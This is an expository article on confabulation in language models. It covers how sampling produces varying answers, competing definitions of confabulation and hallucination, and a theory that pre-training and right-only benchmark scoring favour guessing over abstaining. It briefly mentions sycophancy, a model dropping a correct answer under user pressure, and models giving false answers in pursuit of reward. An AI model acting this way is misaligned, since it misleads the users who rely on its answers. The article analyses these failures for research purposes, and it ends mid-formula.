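# Confabulation in generative models and the verification of machine-generated scientific claims

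## How generative models come to make scientific claims

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from many examples and produces similar new material, such as text, images or the shapes of molecules. Language models, the best-known family, produce text. Scientists now use them to search the literature, write code, analyse data and draft papers. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. When a model lacks the information to answer a question, it sometimes produces a specific, plausible and false statement, a failure researchers call confabulation.

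For example, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, a language model Meta released in 2023, what the protein STARD10 does. The model answered that STARD10 inhibits the mTOR pathway, a signalling route that controls cell growth. In further runs of the same question, it gave three other answers: that STARD10 regulates the cell's internal skeleton during migration, that it suppresses meiotic recombination (the exchange of DNA that precedes the making of sperm and eggs) by blocking an enzyme, and that it promotes the breakdown of lipids (fats and related molecules) in the liver. According to the reference answer, STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein, which carries lipids from one membrane to another inside the cell. The liver answer named the right class of molecule but described breaking lipids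 down rather than moving them.

The test was set up in a way that made errors likely. Farquhar and colleagues left out the background passages that accompany some of their questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. They asked for one brief, complete sentence and did not mention that the model could decline to answer. LLaMA 2 is also several generations old, but current language models still produce answers by the same basic process, which explains how a model can give four different answers to the same question.

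### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are adjustable numbers called weights. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous collection of text. At each position, the network scores every token in its vocabulary for how well it would fit next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next scores higher. The algorithm does this whether or not the text is correct.

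Most leading developers disclose little about pre-training. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole training run, in which the institute's researchers pre-trained their models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including a large collection of academic PDFs.

To answer a question, the trained network scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. The program around it turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Two of the STARD10 answers begin "The stard10 protein functions as a negative regulator of the", but one continues with the mTOR pathway and the other with meiotic recombination. Both continuations are good English and sound like biology, and once the program has picked one, the rest of the sentence has to fit it.

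The program can pick the highest-scoring token every time, which is greedy decoding, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the top candidates. If token *i* has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-service system has four possible next steps, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

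| Next step | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for details | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

To sample, the program lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and generates a number in that range. If the number is 0.70, the program selects "escalate case" at temperature 1, where that step covers 0.637 to 0.839. At temperature 0.5, the same number selects "look up order", which covers 0 to 0.869.

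A deterministic algorithm generates these random-looking numbers from a starting value, called the seed, so the same seed with the same model, text and settings gives the same answer. To measure how much a model's answers vary, Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1, changing only the seed.

Setting the temperature to zero normally switches the program to greedy decoding, but even then a commercial service may give different answers on different days. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, the service processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in score can swap them, and the answers diverge from there. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such variation across several chips and models and found it negligible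 for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Even a fully repeatable system could be inaccurate, for example by attributing the same wrong function to STARD10 every time.

### What post-training, retrieval and agents add

Pre-training yields a "base model", which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into a model that answers questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes the main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits mathematics and code, where a program can test whether the output is correct. For the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training took about 9 days, compared with about 47 days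 for the earlier stages.

Developers also train "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The program generates the tokens in these steps the same way it generates all the others.

Retrieval supplies information that the weights may lack. The system searches the web or a database and adds the results to the context, the text that the model receives before it writes. A passage stating that STARD10 transfers lipids would raise the scores of the right tokens. According to *An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academics*, a search tool greatly reduces the risk of incorrect references. Some risk remains because the search may return the wrong document, and the model still writes its own sentence about the right one and may misstate it.

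An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a search or code to run, the result goes back into the context, and the model produces the next action. Small differences in sampling matter more for an agent than in a chat. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers with the status "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. Every later number in the analysis may depend on which query the agent ran.

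Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) built Kosmos, a large-scale agent for science, at the company Edison Scientific. It takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, then compiles reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

Some generative models produce outputs other than text. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 predict the positions of atoms in a molecule, and weather models produce fields, which are maps of quantities such as temperature and wind.

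### Kinds of scientific claim

A reference implies two claims, that the cited work exists and that it supports the sentence citing it. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for small research groups, credits Li and colleagues with separating these claims in their checking tool. A catalogue search can often settle whether the work exists, but a person or machine has to read it to determine whether it supports the sentence.

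Factual statements such as the one about STARD10 can be tested by experiment. In *Differential lipid selectivity of StARD phospholipid transporters revealed by native MS*, Kirschbaum, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) produced the protein in bacteria and used a mass spectrometer to weigh it together with anything attached to it. More than 95% of it carried a phospholipid, the main type of lipid in cell membranes. When given a mixture of five phospholipids, STARD10 took up three of them in similar amounts, whereas its relative STARD2 took up only one. The team also tested lipid transfer using liposomes (small artificial lipid bubbles) and found that adding phosphate groups to STARD10 stopped the transfer. *Systematic analyses of lipid mobilization by human lipid transfer proteins* found that STARD10 binds two of the same classes of phospholipid, and that human cells with extra STARD10 had altered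 levels of both. A short textbook sentence rests on evidence of this kind, as would any of the model's four answers if it were true.

A mathematical proof is correct if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so checking it requires no experiment. A program can do this once someone has written the proof in a formal language such as Lean. The formal statement must also match the theorem people care about. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that combines language-model agents with Lean and has solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

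The result of a data analysis must at least be reproducible by another analyst using the same data. The conclusion must also follow from that result, which is harder to achieve. Kosmos, for instance, analysed measurements from the brains of cooled mice and almost exactly reproduced the main numerical changes in an unpublished human analysis. It then ruled out one chemical explanation for them. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because the measurements recorded how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it.

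Kosmos's wider record follows the same pattern. Outside scientists judged 102 statements from three of its reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. They could reproduce 85.5% of the statements about data, and could confirm 82.1% of those about the literature and 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation. The sample is small (the last figure works out to 11 of 19 statements), and the developers chose the reports as representative. Still, the evaluators confirmed a much smaller share of the interpretations, which they could not check against a single source or calculation.

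A predicted structure is a claim about where atoms are. It is true, within some tolerance, if the real molecule has that shape, which researchers can check with methods such as X-ray crystallography. Kirschbaum and colleagues used Boltz-2 to predict how a lipid sits inside three related proteins. The STARD2 prediction fitted a measured crystal structure of that protein with a similar lipid. In the STARD10 prediction, the lipid's head pointed a different way, probably because STARD10 lacks a ring of amino acids that holds the head in place in the other two proteins. Other prediction tools gave very similar models, which is reassuring but does not replace a measurement.

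### The path of a claim

Scientific claims usually begin in drafts, which AI can now produce quickly and cheaply. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe one automated system that produces a complete paper for about $15 and another that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. They conclude that AI can often generate plausible research faster than anyone can verify it, and that an early error can grow as the work moves from idea to experiment to manuscript.

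Authors often post the manuscript first on a preprint server, a public archive that accepts papers before peer review. Other researchers can cite it from that day, and journals increasingly cite such work, according to *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026). Peer review comes later, if at all. Reviewers judge whether the argument and methods look sound, but they seldom repeat the work, and a convincing false statement can get past them. Jedlička notes that manuscripts written by one AI system have already passed review at a machine-learning workshop.

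Indexes such as Crossref and OpenAlex then record the paper's title, authors and identifier, and often the works it cites. Readers who find a paper in a respected database may well take its entry as evidence that the contents are right, although the entry shows only that the document exists. Later authors cite the paper, sometimes for a single sentence, and their readers may never open the original.

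False references can enter the literature along the same path. MuninAI cites an audit that estimated that 2025 papers and preprints contained roughly 146,000 of them. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of AI survey papers, leaves open whether later authors copy "chimeric" references, which combine the title, authors and identifier of different works. These combinations are distinctive enough that researchers could use them to trace any copying.

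A false sentence that one model wrote and a journal published can become training text for a later model. Developers filter their training text, for example to remove duplicates and harmful material, but they cannot test every scientific statement in it. The academic collection used to train Olmo 3 alone holds more than 22 million documents of over 8,000 tokens each.

### The two mistakes of a checker

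A person, a program or another model can check a claim at any point on this path and accept or reject it. The checker can err by accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

Farquhar and colleagues' method can flag a correct answer or pass a false one. It compares several answers to the same question and flags a confabulation when their meanings differ. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model gave the correct date, 1 October 1998, but one of the repeated answers gave only the year. The method counted the date and the year as different meanings and flagged the correct answer. It passes a false claim when a model has learned it from its training data and repeats it every time, because the answers agree.

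Reference checks, too, can reject real works and accept invented ones. Indexes often omit workshop papers, theses and technical reports, so a program that rejects every reference it cannot find will reject real works. The *Phantom Citations* audit needed manual checks for this reason. A more lenient program would accept more of these works, but also more invented references.

Readers of the finished literature care most about the residual error rate, the share of accepted claims that are still false. It depends on the checker and also on what reaches the checker. Let f be the share of incoming claims that are false, a the share of false claims that pass, and b the share of true claims that the checker rejects. Then

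residual error rate = f·a / (f·a + (1 − f)(1 − b))

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of false claims and rejects 5% of true ones. If 200 of 1,000 claims are false, it accepts 20 false claims and 760 true ones, for a residual error rate of about 2.6%. If 500 are false, the same checker accepts 50 false claims and 475 true ones, and the residual error rate rises to about 9.5%.

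## What confabulation means

The residual error rate counts false claims of every kind, but a checker may catch some kinds much better than others. Researchers have used "confabulation" both for wrong answers that change when someone repeats the question and for wrong answers that stay the same. Saying that a method detects confabulations can therefore mean two nearly opposite things. Specialists in brain damage disagreed about the word before anyone applied it to language models.

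### Confabulation in patients

Hirstein (2009), in *What is confabulation?*, traces the technical term to German neurologists of the early 1900s, whose patients had a memory disorder called Korsakoff's amnesia. When asked what they had done the day before, these patients described events that had never happened or had happened long ago. A man who had retired 20 years earlier might say he had been at the office doing the year-end inventory. Such patients seem to believe their answers.

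The traditional definition, based on these cases, is that a confabulation is a false report about a memory. Clinicians often add that the patient does not intend to deceive.

Hirstein finds fault with every part of the traditional definition. A patient who has named the wrong day four times may say "Tuesday" on a Tuesday, and it seems arbitrary to call the first four answers confabulations and the fifth something else. Some patients confabulate by pointing or drawing, without making a report. Many confabulations are not about memories. For example, surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of some patients' brains. If such a patient closes his eyes and holds a key in his left hand, only the right half of the brain receives the information, but the left half produces speech. Asked what he is holding, he confidently names a pen or a lighter.

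Without the reference to memory, the definition becomes "a false claim without intent to deceive", which describes every honest mistake. Hirstein proposes an epistemic definition, based on how well the person's belief is supported. A person confabulates if and only if she makes a claim, believes it and is confident of it, while her thought is ill-grounded, she does not know that it is, and she should know. The claim can be true. "Should know" means that a healthy brain would have rejected the thought. On Hirstein's account, confabulation requires two failures, first in a memory or perception and then in the processes that check it. Patients with only the first kind of damage freely admit that they cannot remember.

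*'Faultless' ignorance* (2009) argues that existing epistemic definitions do not give sufficient conditions for confabulation and overlook its possible benefits to the patient, such as preserving a sense of self.

The patient with the key resembles a language model that answers a question about an unfamiliar protein. Both lack the information, and no process detects the gap and produces "I don't know" instead. But several of Hirstein's conditions concern belief and self-knowledge, which have no agreed counterpart in a model. Applying the definition to a model requires replacing those conditions with observable ones, for example by reading "confident" as "stated without hedging".

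### Definitions for generative models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines confabulation very broadly. The generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) describes it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. This includes output that departs from the user's input or contradicts what the system generated earlier in the same context. The volume also mentions invented reasoning and citations that appear to justify an answer. The definition covers errors regardless of their cause, which suits an organisation listing its risks but groups together errors that need quite different remedies.

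Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for answers that are "both wrong and arbitrary", where arbitrary means sensitive to irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is the cancer drug sotorasib, which acts on a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. A model asked for the drug's target, with identical instructions each time, sometimes named G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutant. They exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data were wrong, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation.

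This definition lets a researcher measure arbitrariness without knowing the right answer, but the result depends on the decoding settings. Under greedy decoding the seed has no effect, so a model with the same gap in its information may give the same wrong answer every time.

In October 2026, Kim, Yarin Gal (who also co-wrote the Farquhar paper) and colleagues gave the word a very different meaning in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, without adding any information. If any attempt produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. If every attempt is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, the error is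 a confabulation. If every attempt is wrong but at least one expresses uncertainty, they label the case "expressed uncertainty" and do not count it as a hallucination.

Kim and colleagues justify their choice by the clinical history. Confabulating patients have lost a memory or cannot reach it, so the equivalent error in a model should be one that persists however the question is asked.

The sotorasib error is a confabulation by Farquhar and colleagues' definition and a semantic illusion by Kim and colleagues', because the model sometimes answers correctly. If a model named Sydney as the capital of Australia in every run and under every wording, Farquhar and colleagues would exclude the error as systematic, and Kim and colleagues would call it a confabulation. Both definitions apply when every answer is wrong but the answers differ. The four STARD10 answers would meet both if no rewording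 led the model to give the right function.

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) defines confabulation by the content of a single answer. A program called a sentence encoder turns each text into a point in space and places texts with similar vocabulary and topics close together. An answer counts as a confabulation if it falls outside the region of answers that suit the question, which might happen if it invents an institution or mechanism. A wrong answer such as "Sydney" falls inside the region and counts as a factual error.

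To test the idea, Marín collected 212 pairs of correct and made-up answers. One non-expert wrote all the made-up ones from memory, without looking anything up. In one made-up answer, the gene-editing tool CRISPR works by correcting how proteins fold, an explanation that uses vocabulary from another subject. In another, a US retirement account carries an invented tax, described entirely in the right financial terms. The second answer is close to the correct one, so Marín's measure would classify it as a factual error, even though it was also a guess to fill a gap. Because the measure sorts answers by their wording, it reveals little about where they came from.

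### What this does to comparisons between studies

Confabulations in Farquhar and colleagues' sense vary by definition, so a method that compares repeated answers is well suited to them. Kim and colleagues call confabulations a blind spot. They tested 14 published methods on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The seven methods that rely on uncertainty estimates corrected, on average, 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations they detected. The two papers do not contradict each other, because many of the errors that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations are what Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions.

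Detection differed much less. The same seven methods missed 34.2% of confabulations and 35.6% of semantic illusions, though the rates varied widely by method. The overall difference may be small because many of Kim and colleagues' confabulations also vary from run to run, as the STARD10 answers did.

The labels also depend on how the researchers word their instructions. When the instructions only requested an answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions counted as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added one instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. But someone who asks one of those questions without that instruction can still receive a false answer stated as fact. For estimating how many false claims reach readers, that answer matters more than what the model might have produced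 under another instruction.

Lucky guesses are a further difficulty, since one right answer is enough to reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion. If a model is guessing and has a one in ten chance of being right each time, the chance of at least one right answer in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 65% for ten attempts and 96% for thirty. Real attempts are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. Still, for a typical semantic illusion, Gemma was right on only 17% of the rewordings and Llama on only 13%. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings contained no hints, but that does not rule out lucky guesses. They treat their confabulation rate as an upper limit, because further rewordings can only move questions out of the category.

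Researchers use "hallucination" no more consistently. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 that had the word in their titles. About 40% of the papers used it for any factual error, 35% for a confident or plausible error, 21% for output unfaithful to a source and 4% for output that contradicts itself. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

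### Neighbouring kinds of error

A model that has learned a misconception from its training data tends to repeat it. Better data or a reliable source can correct this kind of systematic error, but asking again cannot. Some systematic errors instead come from missing information, as when a model that lacks the answer makes the same guess every time.

Lying ordinarily requires a speaker to believe one thing and say another in order to deceive. Whether a language model can have such an intention is disputed, but a researcher can check whether the model gives the right answer elsewhere. If it does so whenever nothing rewards the false one, the model had the information, and the false answer did not fill a gap in it.

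Faulty reasoning can start from correct facts. Kosmos, for example, made an error of inference when it drew a conclusion that its data on cooled mice could not establish. But confabulation can also enter a chain of reasoning, such as when a model supports one step with a theorem that does not exist.

Output is unfaithful when it does not match a source the model was given. Researchers working on summaries and translations used "hallucination" in this sense before chatbots were common. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something that cannot be confirmed from the source. Later surveys separated faithfulness (agreement with the source or instructions) from factuality (agreement with the world). Another scheme sorts hallucinations by whether they conflict with the user's input, the model's own earlier text, or known facts.

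Suppose a model summarises a passage that states only that STARD10 transfers lipids. A summary that says the protein breaks lipids down is unfaithful to the passage and false. One that adds that STARD10 binds several phospholipids is unfaithful but true. A faithful summary can also be false if the source is false. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with an AI overview in Google's search results that presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers, a claim that would have passed a check against its source.

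The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term too, distinguishing it from lying in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may say things that are true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply this concept to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, describing the models as indifferent to the truth of their outputs. They distinguish two ways a model could be a bullshitter and argue that models clearly meet at least one. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that the concept does not fit a system that is not an agent.

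Hicks, Humphries and Slater's description of model output as bullshit has some support in pre-training, which takes no account of truth. It fits later training less well, because some of that training rewards correct answers. The description is also of little use for sorting claims. If everything a model produces is bullshit, the term applies equally to a correct launch date for BSkyB's digital service and an invented function for STARD10.

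### The dispute over the words

The best argument for the term "hallucination" is that people already use it. Farquhar and colleagues take its wide use as a sign that it refers to something important, although they think using one name for several mechanisms is unhelpful. In machine learning, the word originally meant filling in details without any basis for them, sometimes on purpose.

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) collect the objections to the term "hallucination". A hallucination is a false perception, so the word suggests that a language model has senses or even consciousness. It may also stigmatise people with mental illness. "Confabulation" avoids the reference to perception and implies no malice. Psychologists also apply it to healthy people, who often fill gaps when they reconstruct a memory.

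But "confabulation", the word NIST chose, also comes from psychiatry and compares a program to a person. A footnote in the NIST document reports similar complaints that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. "Confabulation" now has several incompatible technical senses as well, so a reader who knows one may misread a study that uses another. In a survey of researchers that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% preferred "fabrication", but in ordinary English that word suggests intent.

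Sui and colleagues have a further reason for preferring "confabulation". They define it as an impulse to make a consistent story from the available information, even when there are too few details. People use stories to make sense of events and to communicate, so on this view the same tendency in a model could be valuable.

To test this, they trained a classifier to score how much a text resembles a story, from 0 to 1, and applied it to three dialogue datasets. Replies labelled as hallucinations scored higher on average than other replies in all three: 0.620 against 0.518 in FaithDial, 0.658 against 0.561 in BEGIN, and 0.655 against 0.638 in HaluEval. More story-like replies also tended to be more coherent.

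The evidence is weaker than it first appears. People wrote the original FaithDial replies, so the gap there is not evidence about language models. The comparison group also includes generic and uncooperative replies, which are unlikely to read like stories. HaluEval contains ChatGPT's output, but the difference there is very small, and Marín points out that its creators prompted the model to produce false answers. The relation with coherence is statistically clear but slight, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of how well one quantity predicts another) of 0.004. Sui and colleagues decline to conclude that storytelling causes coherence, and they had not yet tested whether human readers benefit.

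Any benefit to readers would come from fiction, brainstorming and similar uses. In a scientific paper, a false statement is probably harder to notice when it fits into a coherent account.

### Five hard cases

The table applies four of the definitions and the sense adopted at the end of this section to cases where they give different results. It leaves out the traditional clinical definition because a model has no personal past to misremember.

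| Case | Hirstein | NIST | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Sense adopted below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky true guess | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Popular myth, repeated every time | Doubtful | Yes | No | Yes, if no rewording corrects it | No |
| Real paper cited for something it does not say | Yes, if the model had no basis for it | Yes | If the claim changes between runs | If no rewording corrects it | If the model lacked the paper's content |
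| False answer under pressure from the user | Doubtful | Yes | If it changes between runs | Probably not | If the model had no answer to begin with |
| New hypothesis that later proves right | If stated with unjustified confidence | No | No | No | No |

A model that has learned only that sotorasib acts on some KRAS mutant may name the correct one, G12C, by chance. Hirstein would count this as confabulation, like the patient's "Tuesday". The other definitions would not, because they require an error, and a true claim does not add to the residual error rate. The guess can still mislead anyone testing the model, because a score based on right answers counts it the same as an answer the model had learned.

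According to a popular myth, people use only a tenth of their brains. If a model repeats this in every run, the error counts as confabulation under NIST's definition but not under Farquhar and colleagues'. It is hard to tell whether it counts under Hirstein's, because someone who read the myth in an apparently respectable book would have some grounds for believing it.

A model that cites a real paper for a finding the paper does not contain may have had only the title and filled the gap with a likely finding, or it may have had the full text in its context and misstated it, which is unfaithfulness to a source. The resulting sentence may be identical in both cases, so a reader would need a record of what the system retrieved to tell them apart.

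Pressure from a user can produce two different errors. In the first, the model says it does not know, the user insists, and the model invents an answer. Similarly, Hirstein notes that prodding people who have admitted they have no memory of an event is a powerful way to produce false reports. In the second, the model gives the right answer but abandons it when the user objects. The information was available to the model, so this error is a form of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Kim and colleagues' test would probably exclude both errors, the first because the model expressed uncertainty at one point and the second because it was once right.

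A new hypothesis may look like a confabulation because nothing in the literature supports it. Shao defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence, and by that standard a correct but unpopular hypothesis could count as misinformation until the evidence changed. A benchmark with a fixed answer key would also mark it wrong. It is better to judge separately whether the hypothesis is true and whether the model describes the evidence for it accurately. If a model writes that experiments have confirmed an untested idea, that statement is false when written, even if later experiments confirm the idea.

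### The sense used from here on

From here on, confabulation means a plausible, specific and false claim that a model presents as fact when neither its training nor its context gave it enough information to answer. Partial information can be too little, as with the model that had information about the KRAS family but not the mutant. The claim can be a predicted structure as well as a sentence.

The definition requires falsehood because the aim is to estimate how many false claims get past a checker. It requires missing information because a learned myth, a misread source and a lie need different remedies. It does not require the answer to vary between samples. Variation is evidence of a gap, often good evidence, but it depends on the sampling settings, and a model can fill a gap with the same guess every time. The definition probably covers most of the errors that Farquhar and colleagues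 call confabulations, and many of those that Kim and colleagues do.

The main drawback is that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model has a piece of information, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers have to infer it from the model's answers to repeated or reworded questions, or from its internal activity. "Arbitrary error" and "systematic error" are therefore more exact terms when a study measures only whether answers change. "Hallucination" remains the broader term, for studies that use it and for false or unsupported output whose cause is unknown.

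## Why models confabulate and whether they must

Missing information explains why a model cannot give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of "I don't know". The fullest explanation so far is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by three OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

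They argue that pre-training leads a model to produce false statements about facts that follow no pattern, even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that tests rewarding only right answers then favour models that guess.

### The pressure from pre-training

Kalai and colleagues compare producing true text with the simpler task of recognising it. In their "Is-It-Valid" problem, a classifier receives plausible texts and labels each one valid or an error. Half the texts come from the same source as the training data, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. A text is labelled valid if its probability exceeds a threshold.

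Their theorem turns the classifier's mistakes into a minimum error rate for the model:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error, and |E| is the number of them.
- V is the set of valid texts, and |V| is the number of them.
- err is the probability that the model produces a text from E.
- err_iiv is the share of texts that the classifier labels wrongly when the threshold is 1/|E|.
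- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. Among texts above the threshold, it is the gap between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training data.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The classifier accepts a false text only when the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. That text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the classifier's test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

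If the classifier rejects a true text, the model gave that text a probability of at most 1/|E|. Such texts make up some share of the training data, and when δ is small, about the same share of the model's output consists of texts with probabilities that low. True texts can fill only a little of that share, because there are few of them and each has such a low probability, so false texts fill the rest.

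Suppose a model has to state the birthday of someone it has no information about. There are 365 possible statements, one true and 364 false, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. The model has no information that favors any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every statement. It classifies the false half of its test correctly and the true half incorrectly, so err_iiv is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

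Most training text mentions both famous and obscure people. Kalai and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, based on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how many facts the model has never seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The model may still get the once-seen facts right. When items are drawn at random, the share of draws whose item has turned up exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If the training text contains a million birthday statements, and 200,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people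 whose birthday the text never gives. A model that answers those questions in the style of its training text will nearly always give a wrong date.

The estimate applies only when questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text. Einstein's birthday appears there many times, and models seldom get it wrong. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people or proteins should expect more errors than average.

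The "at least 20%" figure also leaves out several correction terms that the theorem subtracts. The largest is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With no miscalibration, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8% for a million birthday statements and about 18% for 100 million. The bound holds with at least 99% probability, and Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get close to the minimum.

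The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which covered neither questions nor abstentions. The newer theorem holds even if the training text contains many examples of "I don't know". Both results depend on facts being arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts, which follow a rule. *Innovation* (2026) explains that their simplest result assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A weaker version lets the probabilities differ from the average by a limited factor.

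Scientific facts often fall between these cases. A model that has learned what STARD10's relatives do has some reason to guess that STARD10 carries lipids, so the birthday calculation would overstate its error rate. The calculation fits arbitrary details better, such as the number of patients in an obscure trial, because they are much harder to infer from related facts.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how once-seen facts, miscalibration and hallucination are related. Kalai and colleagues regard the results as largely confirming their theory. But Miao and Kearns found that the strength of each effect varied greatly with model type, model size and data, so they drew only qualitative conclusions. Counting once-seen facts in a text collection can therefore suggest where errors will be common, but it cannot give a particular model's error rate.

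Invented references do not fit the once-seen explanation well. Authors publicise their work, so a paper's title often appears on many web pages, and models should make few mistakes about it. Yet false references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Kalai and colleagues also attribute mistakes in counting letters to a poor model. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. Models receive tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. The question contained all the information needed, so V3's error was not confabulation in the sense used here, although the first theorem covers it. They also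 list false training text, which produces learned misconceptions, and questions unlike those in training as causes of error.

### Why calibration matters

The theorem gives a useful minimum only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues compare a calibrated model to a weather forecaster whose forecasts of a 30% chance of rain are followed by rain about 30% of the time. A small δ is a much weaker requirement, because δ compares two totals at a single threshold. For example, a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero, even though it would be useless.

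Pre-training tends to keep δ small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, multiplying all their probabilities by the same number and rescaling would improve its training score. A large network can easily make this adjustment, so training should lead it to do so. The preprint applies this reasoning to any model fitted to a probability distribution, not just to those that predict the next word, which is why similar arguments arise for the diffusion models that predict molecular structures.

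δ may not stay small after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but matched it less well afterwards.

### The pressure from tests

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the second half of the argument is that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Under this rule, guessing is better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

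Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention may score lower (3 or 4) than a fair answer with factual errors (5 or 6).

They propose to penalise wrong answers and print the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. Let t be the confidence above which a model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

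p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

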